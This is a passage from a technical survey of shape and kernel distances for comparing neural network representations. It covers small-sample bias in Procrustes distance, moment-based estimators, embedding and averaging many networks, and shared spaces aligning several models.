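where $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariances over the whole population and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the cross-covariance. The plug-in estimator puts sample covariances, such as $\hat\Sigma_{XY}=\frac1MX^\top Y$, into the same formulas. It is the ordinary Procrustes distance divided by $\sqrt M$. The sample traces are unbiased and settle quickly, because each is an average of $M$ single numbers. The nuclear norm is the difficult part.

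### Why small samples make networks look alike

The best rotation for a sample always fits that sample at least as well as the best rotation for the population does. Part of the extra fit comes from chance correlations that would vanish on new inputs. The sample nuclear norm is therefore too large on average, and the squared distance too small.

In the extreme case of two inputs, the angular distance is zero between any two networks that each respond differently to them. After centering, each network's responses are two points on opposite sides of the origin, and a rotation can always align one pair with the other.

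With more inputs the effect weakens slowly. Suppose all $N$ neurons in each of two networks respond with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the true similarity is 0. Each entry of $\hat\Sigma_{XY}$ averages $M$ products with mean 0 and variance 1, so it is roughly Gaussian with variance $1/M$. Random-matrix theory gives the singular values of such a matrix when $N$ is large and $M$ is much larger. They spread from 0 to $2\sqrt{N/M}$ with a density shaped like a quarter circle, and their mean is $\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{N/M}$. The nuclear norm is $N$ times this mean, and each trace is about $N$, so

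$$\cos\hat\theta\approx\frac{8}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac NM}\approx0.849\sqrt{\frac NM}.$$

With 10,000 inputs, two unrelated networks appear to have a similarity of 0.085 if they have 100 neurons each, and 0.19 if they have 512. Reducing the similarity to 0.05 for the 512-neuron networks would take about 148,000 inputs. The formula no longer applies when the number of inputs $M$ is at most the number of neurons $N$. In that case, the similarity for large matrices is $1-M/(4N)$.

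| Inputs per neuron, $M/N$ | Estimated similarity | Estimated angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 13° |
| 1 | 0.75 | 41° |
| 10 | 0.27 | 75° |
| 100 | 0.085 | 85° |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 88° |
| Unlimited | 0 | 90° |

The bias is usually much smaller when the networks are related. If each of 512 neurons in $X$ has a correlation $\rho$ with one partner in $Y$ and none with the rest, the excess similarity is about

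$$\frac{(1-\rho^2)N}{4\rho M}.$$

For $\rho=0.5$ and 10,000 inputs, the estimate is about 0.52. Two networks that share 256 identical neurons and have 256 unrelated ones each also have a true similarity of 0.5, but their estimate is about 0.58. Sampling errors can raise or lower a large singular value, so they mostly cancel, but they can only raise one whose true value is zero. The bias therefore depends on how the similarity is spread over directions, and no single correction factor fits every pair.

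### Bounds on the error

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, bounded the plug-in error for a general pair of networks. They assume that the true mean response is zero and that no response vector is longer than $B\sqrt N$, as happens if no neuron's activity exceeds $B$. Their Theorem 1 states that, with high probability,

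$$\frac{|\hat d^2-d^2|}{N}\ \le\ \frac{2B^2N\sqrt{\log(2N)}}{\sqrt M}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many inputs, and twice as many neurons also call for four times as many inputs. Theorem 2 gives a case in which the estimator does badly, namely two networks whose neurons all take the values $+B$ and $-B$ at random. As $N$ grows with $M$ much larger still, the error is

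$$\frac{|\hat d^2-d^2|}{N}=\frac{16B^2}{3\pi}\sqrt{\frac NM},$$

which is the quarter-circle calculation again. The two results agree that the error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt M$. They differ by a factor of about $\sqrt N$, so Pospisil and colleagues could not tell whether doubling the neurons requires twice as many inputs or four times as many.

The gap between the upper bound and the known bad case matters in practice. With $B=1$, 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs, the leading term of the upper bound is 4.6, although the error cannot exceed 2 for any pair of networks. The error in the known bad case is 0.17.

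A shorter argument closes the gap for the average error. The nuclear norm of an $N\times N$ matrix is at most $\sqrt N$ times its Frobenius norm, and the mean squared Frobenius norm of $\hat\Sigma_{XY}-\Sigma_{XY}$ is at most $B^4N^2/M$. Adding the errors in the two traces gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E|\hat d^2-d^2|}{N}\ \le\ 2B^2\sqrt{\frac NM}+\frac{B^2}{\sqrt M}.$$

This is 0.21 in the example, close to the 0.17 of the bad case. Doubling the number of neurons therefore requires about twice as many inputs. The original proof loses a factor of $\sqrt N$ because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. It allows for all the variance lying in one direction, then multiplies the largest singular value of the error matrix by $N$.

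### An estimator built from moments

Pospisil and colleagues also propose an estimator with less bias. Let $\sigma_n$ be the singular values of the true cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XY}$. The method does not estimate them one by one. It estimates sums of their even powers,

$$W_p=\sum_n\sigma_n^{2p},$$

and combines these moments into an approximation of $\sum_n\sigma_n$.

The moments have unbiased estimates. For $p=1$, take two different inputs, with responses $x_1,x_2$ in one network and $y_1,y_2$ in the other. The product $(x_1^\top x_2)(y_1^\top y_2)$ has expectation $W_1$, so averaging it over pairs of inputs gives an unbiased estimate. The plug-in calculation also includes each input paired with itself, and those products, $\|x_1\|^2\|y_1\|^2$, are never negative. Leaving them out removes the bias. Higher moments work in the same way, with products over $2p$ different inputs. (Apart from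 normalization, $W_1$ is the numerator of linear CKA.)

The nuclear norm is the sum of the square roots of the $\sigma_n^2$, so the next step replaces the square root with a polynomial. After scaling the matrix so that no $\sigma_n$ exceeds 1,

$$\sqrt x\approx\sum_{p=0}^P\gamma_px^p\quad(0\le x\le1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_*\approx\sum_{p=0}^P\gamma_pW_p.$$

Polynomials approximate the square root poorly near zero, where its slope is infinite. The best straight line, $x+\frac18$, is off by as much as 0.125, and the largest error of the best polynomial of degree $P$ falls only as about $0.14/P$. An error of 0.01 needs a polynomial of degree 14, whose top term averages products over 28 different inputs. Such averages vary widely from sample to sample, so raising the degree reduces the bias of the estimate but increases its variance.

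The method chooses the coefficients to balance the two errors. It minimizes

$$\Big(N\max_{0\le x\le1}\Big|\sqrt x-\sum_p\gamma_px^p\Big|\Big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_p\gamma_p\hat W_p\Big].$$

The left term is the square of the largest possible bias, which would occur if every $\sigma_n^2$ fell where the polynomial fits worst. Bootstrapping estimates the variance by recomputing the moments on inputs drawn with replacement from the sample. The minimization problem is a quadratic program, a type of optimization that standard software solves quickly, and the analyst can add a cap on the bias. The confidence interval extends in both directions by the largest possible bias plus the usual multiple of the standard deviation, so it is wider than one that reflects only random variation.

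### Tests on simulations, mice and image classifiers

In Pospisil and colleagues' simulations with Gaussian responses, the plug-in estimator overstated low similarities, while the moment estimator stayed close to the true similarity over the whole range but varied more. When the true similarity was fixed at 0.2 and the number of neurons increased, the plug-in estimator's bias grew quickly, whereas the moment estimator's variance grew instead. The 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded the true similarity in only 2.3 per cent of simulations. These conditions favoured the moment estimator because it was given the true traces and the true covariance of its moments.

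A harder test used recordings from the visual cortex of seven mice, each of which saw 2,800 natural images twice. The responses were noisy, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.1, so Pospisil and colleagues kept only the 80 clearest neurons per recording. They arranged comparisons with a known answer:

- For a true similarity of 0, they compared two groups of 40 neurons on different sets of 400 images. The moment estimator was correct on average, and its intervals always contained 0. The plug-in estimator was too high, as expected, since white responses of this size would give about 0.27.
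- For a true similarity of 1, they compared one group of 40 neurons with itself on the two repeats of 400 images. Here the moment estimator was *more* biased than the plug-in estimator, and its intervals covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

When the true similarity is 1, the plug-in estimator does well because overfitting can raise its estimate very little. The moment estimator can still be well below 1 because it has to approximate a square root from noisy moments.

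For two different groups of 40 neurons seeing the same 400 images, the moment estimate of similarity was near 0.5, with intervals from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, or 70 per neuron, the true similarity most likely lay between 0.25 and 0.75. Even for the best neurons in each recording, that many images ruled out only extreme values.

The last test compared 100 units from the penultimate layers of two ResNet-50 image classifiers with different training procedures. The reference value came from 432,064 images, or over 4,000 per unit. At that ratio, the bias for white responses is at most about 0.01. On small samples, the plug-in similarity was up to three times too high, and it improved slowly with more images. The moment estimator had little bias even on the smallest samples, but its variance was again higher.

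### Bias that varies between networks

The bias depends on the networks, so it can change the ranking of network pairs. Pospisil and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units from the two ResNets and estimated each set's similarity from 50 images. The bias had a correlation of −0.31 with effective dimensionality (the participation ratio of the variances), so sets with higher dimensionality tended to have less bias. A training method that appears to make networks more alike may therefore only have changed their dimensionality, and the bias would also distort a map or clustering of many networks.

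This effect may be reversed on other data. Two unrelated networks with $k$ equally strong directions have a spurious similarity of about $0.849\sqrt{k/M}$, which increases with the dimensionality $k$. The sets of ResNet units also differed in true similarity, which affects the bias.

Effective dimensionality is also an imperfect guide because strong directions dominate it, while weak ones produce much of the bias. Suppose two unrelated 100-neuron networks each have half their variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 99. Their effective dimensionality is only 4, but with 10,000 inputs their spurious similarity is about 0.05, compared with 0.017 for networks with four equal directions. Comparing the full lists of variances is therefore a better check for the confound. Estimates of effective dimensionality are biased in small samples too. *Estimating Dimensionality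 of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) offers a correction that handles noise with two repeats of each input.

### Sample size and the alignment group

The choice of permitted alignments affects the bias too. In 2021, Williams and colleagues recomputed distances between the last convolutional layers of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, using random subsets of the images. Distances that permit more flexible alignments needed more images before their estimates stabilized. From strictest to most flexible, the alignments they tried were one-to-one matching of neurons, rotation, rotation after partial whitening, and any invertible linear map. The distance that flattens the whole layer was still rising with all 10,000 test images, while the one that rotates only the channels levelled off with far fewer.

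If two unrelated networks have white-noise responses, with $N=512$ neurons each and $M=10{,}000$ inputs, one-to-one matching produces a spurious similarity of at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/M}\approx0.035$, compared with 0.19 for rotations. The mean canonical correlation is also about 0.19, so whitening adds almost nothing to the spurious similarity when responses are already white. In real layers, whitening scales weak directions up to the strength of strong ones, which gives the rotation more directions to overfit.

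The curves come from one pair of networks, and they show when an estimate stops changing, which does not prove that it has reached the true value. The curve for partial whitening may also change because the metric itself depends on the number of inputs, as an earlier section explained.

### Too few neurons

An analyst can record every neuron in an artificial network, but only a sample of the neurons in a brain. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) uses random-matrix theory to show that recording too few neurons makes CCA and CKA underestimate the similarity of two populations, the opposite of the error caused by too few inputs. This happens because sampling error spreads each true principal direction across many estimated ones. The paper also gives a denoising method that infers the similarity of the full populations.

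In the white-noise example, the same two matrices can have a true similarity of 0 or 1. If the neurons are fixed and the inputs are a sample, the two sets of neurons are unrelated and the true similarity is 0. If the inputs are fixed, the neurons are a sample from two large populations, and every input evokes its own independent pattern in each population, then both populations place all inputs equally far apart. Their kernels are therefore identical and the true similarity is 1. With as many inputs as neurons, the plug-in estimate is 0.75, which is wrong in both cases. *Centered Kernel Distance* gives the corresponding plug-in CKA as $1/(1+M/N)$, or 0.5.

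The same paper proves that no unbiased estimator of the squared Procrustes distance exists when neurons are sampled. In its example, every neuron of network $X$ has the same tuning curve $\varphi_1$. Each neuron of network $Y$ has this curve with probability $p$ and an unrelated curve $\varphi_2$ otherwise. The true squared distance is $2-2\sqrt p$. The recorded neurons provide information about $p$ only through the number of the $N_Y$ neurons that have curve $\varphi_1$, and the expected value of any function of that number is a polynomial in $p$. Since $\sqrt p$ is not a polynomial, no estimator is unbiased for every $p$. The moment estimator has the same limitation because it approximates a square root with a polynomial.

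CKA has a similar problem. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual correction, which leaves out products of an input with itself, does not remove all the bias from the denominator. The denominator multiplies each kernel by itself, so both factors are computed from the same neurons. The paper corrects for this too, but a slight bias remains because CKA divides one estimate by the square root of others.

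The plain distance between kernels escapes the problem, and *Centered Kernel Distance* bounds the variance of its squared estimate by a constant times

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}.$$

The complexity of the inputs does not appear in this rate. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons per network, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, compared with 0.04 for 10,000 inputs and 50 neurons per network. The paper therefore advises keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons similar. This advice suits an unbiased estimator, whose only error is variance, but not the plug-in Procrustes distance, which is strongly biased when $M$ and $N$ are equal and responses are close to white. The paper notes that no comparable analysis of the Procrustes distance exists yet.

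Extrapolation is another possible remedy. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) studies a related quantity, the Wasserstein distance between Gaussians fitted to two sets of image features. One of its estimators doubles the value computed from two thirds of the sample and subtracts the value computed from one third, which cancels any bias proportional to $1/M$. The Procrustes similarity of the correlated networks above has a bias of that form, so extrapolation should reduce it. The bias between unrelated networks is proportional to $1/\sqrt M$, and the same method would leave 72 per cent of it.

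### A procedure for practical use

1. Decide what is a sample. For two artificial networks with every neuron recorded, only the inputs are. For brain recordings the neurons are too, and no current method fully corrects a Procrustes distance for both.

2. Compute $0.849\sqrt{N/M}$, with $N$ the number of neurons or, for a convolutional layer with stacked positions, the number of channels. Positions within an image are correlated, so counting each one as a separate input is too optimistic. If the result is small compared with the differences under study, the plug-in estimate is adequate.

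3. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that its responses no longer correspond to the inputs of $X$, and recompute the similarity several times. The average is the spurious similarity for these particular layers, whatever their variances. It should not simply be subtracted from the estimate, because the bias is smaller when networks are related.

4. Split the inputs in half, fit the rotation on one half and measure the similarity on both. On average, the fitted half gives too high a value and the held-out half too low a value, so the two bracket the truth. For the 512-neuron networks with a true similarity of 0.5 and 10,000 inputs, they give about 0.54 and 0.46. For unrelated white networks, the held-out value averages zero.

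5. If the bracket is too wide, add inputs. If that is impossible, permit fewer alignments, or reduce each layer to its main principal components, which changes the question to one about strong directions. The moment estimator is worth trying when the similarity is likely to be low. When it is likely to be near 1, the plug-in estimate is better.

6. Use the same inputs, and as far as possible the same number of neurons, for every pair in a collection. Then check whether the distances follow the layers' variances or dimensionality more closely than the factor of interest.

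7. For noisy responses, present every input at least twice. Noise inflates the traces and lowers the similarity, and multiplying the responses from two repeats, as Pospisil and colleagues do, removes this effect. If both groups of neurons come from one recording, they may share noise, so take $X$ from one repeat and $Y$ from the other.

8. Report $M$, $N$, the shuffled value and the bracket alongside each distance. A bootstrap interval is not a substitute. Resampling adds a second layer of chance correlation, which makes the spurious similarity of unrelated networks about 1.4 times as large, and the interval may exclude the true value altogether.

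## Embedding, clustering and averaging many networks

A collection of $K$ networks has $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise distances, or 1,999,000 for 2,000 networks. That is too many to read, so an analyst has to summarize the distances by grouping the networks, placing them as points in Euclidean space, or averaging them.

### Neighbours and trees

The simplest summary lists each network's nearest neighbours. If those neighbours share a property, such as a training setting, one can predict that the network has it too, as Duong and colleagues did with autoencoders.

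Hierarchical clustering starts with every network in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram. The result depends on how one measures the distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, and complete linkage uses the farthest pair. Ward's rule, which Williams and colleagues used, merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between members and their cluster centres.

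### Multidimensional scaling

Many standard tools, including regression and principal component analysis (PCA), need coordinates instead of distances. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) supplies them. It looks for points $y_1,\dots,y_K$ in $L$ dimensions whose distances match the table as closely as possible, by minimizing

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(\theta_{ij}-\|y_i-y_j\|\big)^2,$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angular Procrustes distance between networks $i$ and $j$. The algorithm SMACOF starts from an arbitrary arrangement and improves it in rounds. To update $y_i$, it takes each other point $y_j$ and finds the place on the line from $y_j$ through $y_i$ that lies at the correct distance $\theta_{ij}$ from $y_j$. The new $y_i$ is the average of all these places and its old position. No round increases the total error, but different starting arrangements can end in different places.

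Williams and colleagues measured the quality of an embedding by the distortion of each pair,

$$\max\left(\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\|y_i-y_j\|},\ \frac{\|y_i-y_j\|}{\theta_{ij}}\right).$$

A value of 1.05 means that the embedded distance is about 5 per cent too long or too short.

Some collections of networks have no exact Euclidean embedding in any number of dimensions, even though $\theta$ is a metric. One example is four one-neuron networks with responses $u_1$, $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$, $u_2$ and $(u_2-u_1)/\sqrt2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the orthonormal patterns from the first section. Because the distance ignores the sign of a neuron, these networks form a ring, with neighbours 45 degrees apart and opposite networks 90 degrees apart. In Euclidean space, the second and fourth networks would both have to lie exactly halfway between the first and third, so they would coincide instead of being 90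 degrees apart. The least distorted embedding in any number of dimensions is a square, which distorts every distance by 19 per cent.

### Mouse brain regions and image classifiers

Real collections can be closer to flat than this ring. Williams and colleagues embedded two of them, the 48 mouse brain regions and the 2,000 image classifiers in which they had counted violations of the triangle inequality, and found that about 20 dimensions gave a good embedding. With enough dimensions, 95 per cent of the distances were distorted by at most about 5 per cent for the brain regions and 10 per cent for the classifiers.

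The result for the classifiers is more impressive because their embedding has to fit far more distances per adjustable number. Not counting shifts and rotations of the whole arrangement, an embedding of 48 points in 20 dimensions has 750 adjustable numbers to fit 1,128 distances, while the embedding of the 2,000 classifiers has 39,790 to fit almost two million.

For the brain regions, the researchers pooled neurons across recording sessions, averaged responses over ten showings of a film, and reduced each region to 100 principal components. Applying PCA to the embedded points separated cortical from subcortical regions along the first axis, and the layers of the primary visual cortex lay close together. The distances don't use anatomical information, so this agreement is evidence that they capture something real. However, the distances are probably too short. The researchers smoothed the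 responses over time with a standard deviation of 20 frames, so the 1,600 frames amount to only about 30 independent inputs. With so few inputs and 100 components per region, chance correlations would make even unrelated regions look similar.

They then used kernel ridge regression to predict each region's place in the anatomical hierarchy, a published score based on the wiring between regions, from its position in the embedding. They did this for 29 regions, after removing two outliers with exceptionally high and low scores. The error bars show how much the predictions varied over 100 different embeddings. This regression can fit almost any set of scores. If all 29 regions were one radian apart, so that their positions carried no information about hierarchy, a fit to all 29 scores would still reproduce each region's deviation from the average to within 2 per cent. Only predictions for regions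 left out of the fit would be informative, and the supplement describes a held-out set for the classifiers but not for the brain regions.

The classifiers came from NAS-Bench-101, a database of 423,624 architectures that share a common skeleton. Williams and colleagues chose 2,000 at random and compared every pair at five layers, using the CIFAR-10 test images. These comparisons, together with pilot experiments and others left out of the paper, took 260 core-years. The paper's text gives the number of test images as $10^5$, but a figure caption gives $10^4$, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The difference matters for the final layer, which has 512 channels and a single position per image. With 100,000 images instead of 10,000, the spurious similarity between unrelated white-noise layers would fall from 0.19 to 0.06.

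The axes of an MDS embedding are arbitrary, so the researchers used Procrustes analysis again to align the embeddings of the five layers. Networks that were close together at the middle layer were usually close at the other four. Regressions on the embedded positions also predicted test accuracy for held-out architectures, moderately well even from early layers. These include the first layer, a convolution with the same design in all 2,000 networks. Williams and colleagues conclude that differences in this layer between networks must come from the training signal passed back through the rest of each network.

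### Why two-dimensional maps mislead

Setting $L=2$ in MDS produces a map that can be drawn on paper, but the map can show structure that does not exist. For example, four one-neuron networks with mutually uncorrelated responses are all 90 degrees apart. Four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but not in a plane. The best arrangement in the plane is a square, whose diagonals are 41 per cent longer than its sides. The map therefore seems to show two pairs of opposites, but which networks are paired depends only on the starting arrangement. The distortion is worse for larger collections. If 48 networks were all equally far apart, any two-dimensional map would get at least one distance wrong by a factor of 2.5 or more.

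Williams and colleagues recommend embedding in about 20 dimensions and then using PCA to plot the two directions in which the points vary most. For the brain regions, this map looked visibly different from the one made by direct two-dimensional MDS. Projecting points onto a plane can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two regions that are far apart on the PCA map are at least that far apart in the 20-dimensional embedding. Two that look close may still differ in the 18 directions that the map leaves out. Direct two-dimensional MDS lengthens some distances and shortens others, so two regions may be either closer together or farther apart than its map shows.

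### Does the triangle inequality matter in practice?

Williams and colleagues clustered the brain regions twice, once with $\theta$ and once with the uncorrected score $1-\cos\theta$. The two dendrograms were about 85.1 per cent similar by a published measure of agreement. They present the difference as a practical consequence of using a score that is not a metric.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the triangle inequality. The two scores rank all pairs identically, so they give the same nearest neighbours, and single and complete linkage would produce trees with the same branches. Ward's rule differs because it adds up squared distances, and a nonlinear change of scale can change which sum is smaller even when no distances violate the triangle inequality. For example, distances of 41 and 57 degrees average 49 degrees, but the average of their uncorrected scores corresponds to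 an angle of 49.5 degrees. A competing merge at 49.2 degrees would be chosen under the second average but not the first. The 85.1 per cent figure also needs a baseline, such as the similarity between trees built from two halves of the film.

Embedded points always obey the triangle inequality, so MDS has to change any scores that violate it, and the change can be large. Violations are rare among brain regions and may seem minor to analysts who already accept distortions of 5 or 10 per cent, but a single violation can cause a much larger distortion. The three small networks of the first section, for example, have uncorrected scores of 0.293, 0.293 and 1. The closest arrangement of three points has distances of 0.431, 0.431 and 0.862, which overstates the short ones by 47 per cent. Under $\theta$ the distances are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, and three points on a line reproduce them exactly.

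For a small collection of fairly dissimilar networks, the uncorrected score would probably lead to much the same conclusions. The arccosine correction matters more for large collections of similar networks and for searches that rely on the triangle inequality. It takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it out. The ring of one-neuron networks shows that the correction does not guarantee a good embedding, so one should also report the distortion.

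### A network's layers as a path

The points in an embedding can also be layers of one network. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, treated an image classifier as a path from the raw pixels to the correct labels, with each block of layers as one step. They asked whether each step moves the representation closer to the labels.

This requires shortest paths and angles as well as distances. Most of their results use the angle between kernels, $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$, which they found easiest to interpret. Kernels scaled to norm one lie on a sphere, so the shortest path between two of them, $A$ and $B$, at an angle $\Omega$, is the arc

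$$\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}A+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}B,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

The same formula gives the shortest path between two shapes if $A$ and $B$ are pre-shapes and one rotates $B$ to match $A$ first.

In ResNet and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the paths were indirect, with successive steps meeting at angles close to 90 degrees. For every 0.1 radians of progress towards the labels, a step also moved about 0.3 radians sideways, so a typical step pointed about 72 degrees away from its target. The angles began slightly above 90 degrees and settled towards 90 degrees during training, so the paths became slightly less straight, although Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten them. The right-angled turns also appeared under the shape metrics and under a third kind of distance between kernels.

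Wide and deep ResNets followed roughly the same route, and the deeper ones divided it into smaller steps.

The detours may mean that networks are inefficient, or that a single block cannot move directly towards the labels. Lange and colleagues suggest the detours may also mean that none of these distances measures how hard a transformation is to compute. Such a measure would probably not be symmetric, because undoing a transformation can be harder than doing it. Lange and colleagues compared layers on 1,000 images and checked that the results varied little between random draws of images, but this check does not detect the bias that arises when a layer has many more neurons than there are images.

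### Averaging networks

Averaging representation matrices entry by entry fails for the same reason as subtracting them. The matrices $X$ and $-X$ differ only by a reflection of every neuron's axis, so their Procrustes distance is zero, but their average is the zero matrix. One has to align the networks first, but the best alignment depends on the average itself.

Gower's generalized Procrustes analysis solves this with a loop:

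1. Center every matrix and give all of them the same width by zero-padding or PCA. Scale each to norm one if overall response strength should not count.
2. Choose a starting template $T$, for example the first network.
3. Rotate or reflect each network to match the template, using the ordinary Procrustes solution.
4. Replace the template with the average of the aligned networks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the template stops changing.

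The quantity that the loop reduces is

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\|X_kQ_k-T\|_F^2.$$

Step 3 minimizes it over the rotations $Q_k$ and step 4 over the template, so it never increases. With the best rotations, each term is the squared Procrustes distance $d(X_k,T)^2$. The loop therefore looks for the mean shape, the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the networks. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) uses the names barycentre, Fréchet mean and Karcher mean for this point.

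After the last round, the size of the template shows how well the networks agree, because

$$\frac1K\sum_kd(X_k,T)^2=\frac1K\sum_k\|X_k\|_F^2-\|T\|_F^2.$$

If every network has norm one, the template also has norm one when the networks are equivalent, and it shrinks as they diverge.

The loop's result can depend on the starting template. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) start from the plain average of the unaligned matrices and note that the loop reaches only a local minimum. If the matrices are $X$ and $-X$, their average is zero, so every rotation fits it equally well and the loop may stop at once without aligning anything. Starting from one of the networks avoids this.

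#### The mean as a kernel

If the template is wide enough, the kernel $TT^\top$ of the mean shape is the Bures barycentre of the networks' kernels, meaning that it minimizes the total squared Bures distance to them. This follows because the Procrustes distance between two networks equals the Bures distance between their kernels. The barycentre differs from the ordinary average of the kernels. For example, if two one-neuron networks have the same response pattern with amplitudes 1 and 3, their mean shape has amplitude 2 and its kernel has a trace of 4, while the average of their kernels has a trace of 5.

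The template's width can affect both the mean and whether it is unique. For example, three one-neuron networks might have responses in one plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, so that every pair is 60 degrees apart up to a sign flip. With a one-neuron template, the best mean is any one of the three networks shrunk to two thirds of its size, which gives a total squared distance of 1.67. With a second neuron in the template, the mean is unique. It has two uncorrelated neurons of equal strength, lies equally far from all three networks, and lowers the total to 1.5.

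The squared Bures distance from a fixed kernel is a convex function of the other kernel, so when the search covers all kernels, every local minimum is also a global one. A template with few neurons restricts the search to low-rank kernels, which do not form a convex set, so separate minima can appear.

A wide template does not always make the mean unique. Two one-neuron networks with uncorrelated responses have infinitely many means, much as every point on the equator is equally far from both poles. The mean is guaranteed to be unique if at least one kernel has the full rank of $M-1$, which requires at least $M-1$ neurons. Most comparisons use more inputs than neurons, so they don't meet this condition. The mean may still be unique, as it was for the three networks. Running the loop from several starting templates and comparing the totals is a quick check.

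### One shared space for many models

The loop yields an average and, for each network, a rotation into a common space. Researchers in 2026 used it mostly for the rotations. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, point out that the number of separate maps between pairs of models grows quickly. These maps also need not agree, so translating from model A to B and then to C can give a different result from translating directly from A to C. If every model instead has one map into a shared space, every route between two models gives the same result. Ten models then need ten maps, and a new model needs only one more.

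They tested this on transcripts of talks in ten languages, using a different language model for each language. They measured retrieval by taking the vector for a sentence in one language, finding the nearest vector in another, and checking whether it belonged to the translation. The table gives the average success rate over pairs of languages.

| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages |
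|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rotation for each pair | 0.571 | 0.471 | 0.430 |
| Generalized Procrustes analysis | 0.572 | 0.474 | 0.433 |
| Generalized CCA | 0.628 | 0.531 | 0.487 |
| Procrustes plus a trained correction | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.503 |

The shared space did about as well as the separate rotations, so its advantages in this test are consistency and fewer maps. The methods in the last two rows did better because they can distort each model's geometry. Generalized CCA allows linear maps that stretch or shrink directions, and the correction is a small neural network that moves each vector towards the average direction for its sentence.

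In the same paper, Achara and colleagues grouped short user requests by intent within each of ten models. Agreement with the true groups, on an index where 1 is perfect, was 0.198 both before and after Procrustes alignment, and 0.300 with the correction. Alignment could not change the score because a rotation preserves all distances within a model, and therefore its clusters. The shared space did help in another test, on two image classifiers that matched poorly because their training images differed. Comparing them through a shared space improved the match, and the improvement grew with the number of models in that space.

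Saha and colleagues aligned larger pools of networks. They used 45,000 images to put 21 image classifiers into one space, then tested retrieval on 5,000 others. Success rates ranged from 0.64 to 0.87 across models, against 0.0002 by chance. For 12 language models tested on 300 held-out sentences, the rates ranged from 0.55 to 0.97, against 0.003 by chance. They also aligned two language models and two image models in a single space, using only 800 captioned pictures. On 200 new pairs, the picture nearest to a caption was the right one 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for CLIP, a model trained on paired pictures and text. CLIP was much better at finding the right caption for a picture, with 58.0 per cent correct compared with 41.5 per cent for the aligned models.

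Two networks can have a high retrieval rate and still be far apart in shape distance. If each network has 500 equally strong directions and they share half of them, then after alignment the vectors for the same input have a cosine of about 0.5, while those for different inputs have cosines near zero, give or take 0.045. Retrieval among 5,000 inputs would be almost perfect, yet the angular Procrustes distance between the networks is 60 degrees. Consistent with this, the average correlation between matching coordinates in the pools of Saha and colleagues was only 0.35 to 0.53 for the image models and 0.48 to 0.58 for the language models.

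A shared space also allows comparisons one input at a time. Saha and colleagues scored each input by the average cosine between the models' aligned vectors for it. Images typical of their category scored high, as did sentences that were predictable under a language model. The scores were not significantly related to how memorable or recognizable people find an image, and they became unreliable for a category of images missing from the alignment set. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) uses the aligned vectors to split each model's representation into a part that the models share and a part private to that model.

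Models with different architectures can also share a space, at least at their last layers. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) aligned four transformers and Mamba, a language model without the transformers' attention mechanism. All five have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The team wrote two sets of 200 short texts, averaged each model's activations over the words of a text, and reduced them to 100 principal components. At the final layer, retrieval among 32 held-out texts succeeded 91 per cent of the time on one set and 93 per cent on the other, compared with 82 and 85 per cent for separate linear regressions between pairs of models.

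That gain probably comes from the restriction to rotations, not from the shared space. Each regression had up to four million free parameters and only 128 texts to fit them, so it could overfit badly. Achara and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing the shared space with separate rotations, and found almost no difference. In the middle layers, where the models' geometries differ by more than a rotation, the regressions did better than the shared space, with 56 to 67 per cent against 26 to 40 per cent.

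The space of Gabriel and colleagues worked for commands and lists, which were not used to fit it, but not for mathematical notation, where the success rate was 30 per cent among ten candidates. They also tried to use a question's position in the space to choose which of the five models should answer it, but this did not beat always using the strongest model on any of four kinds of task. Pythia's correct answers clustered together in the space, but this only reflected the type of question, since Pythia had answered 21 of 24 factual questions correctly and none of 24 arithmetic questions.
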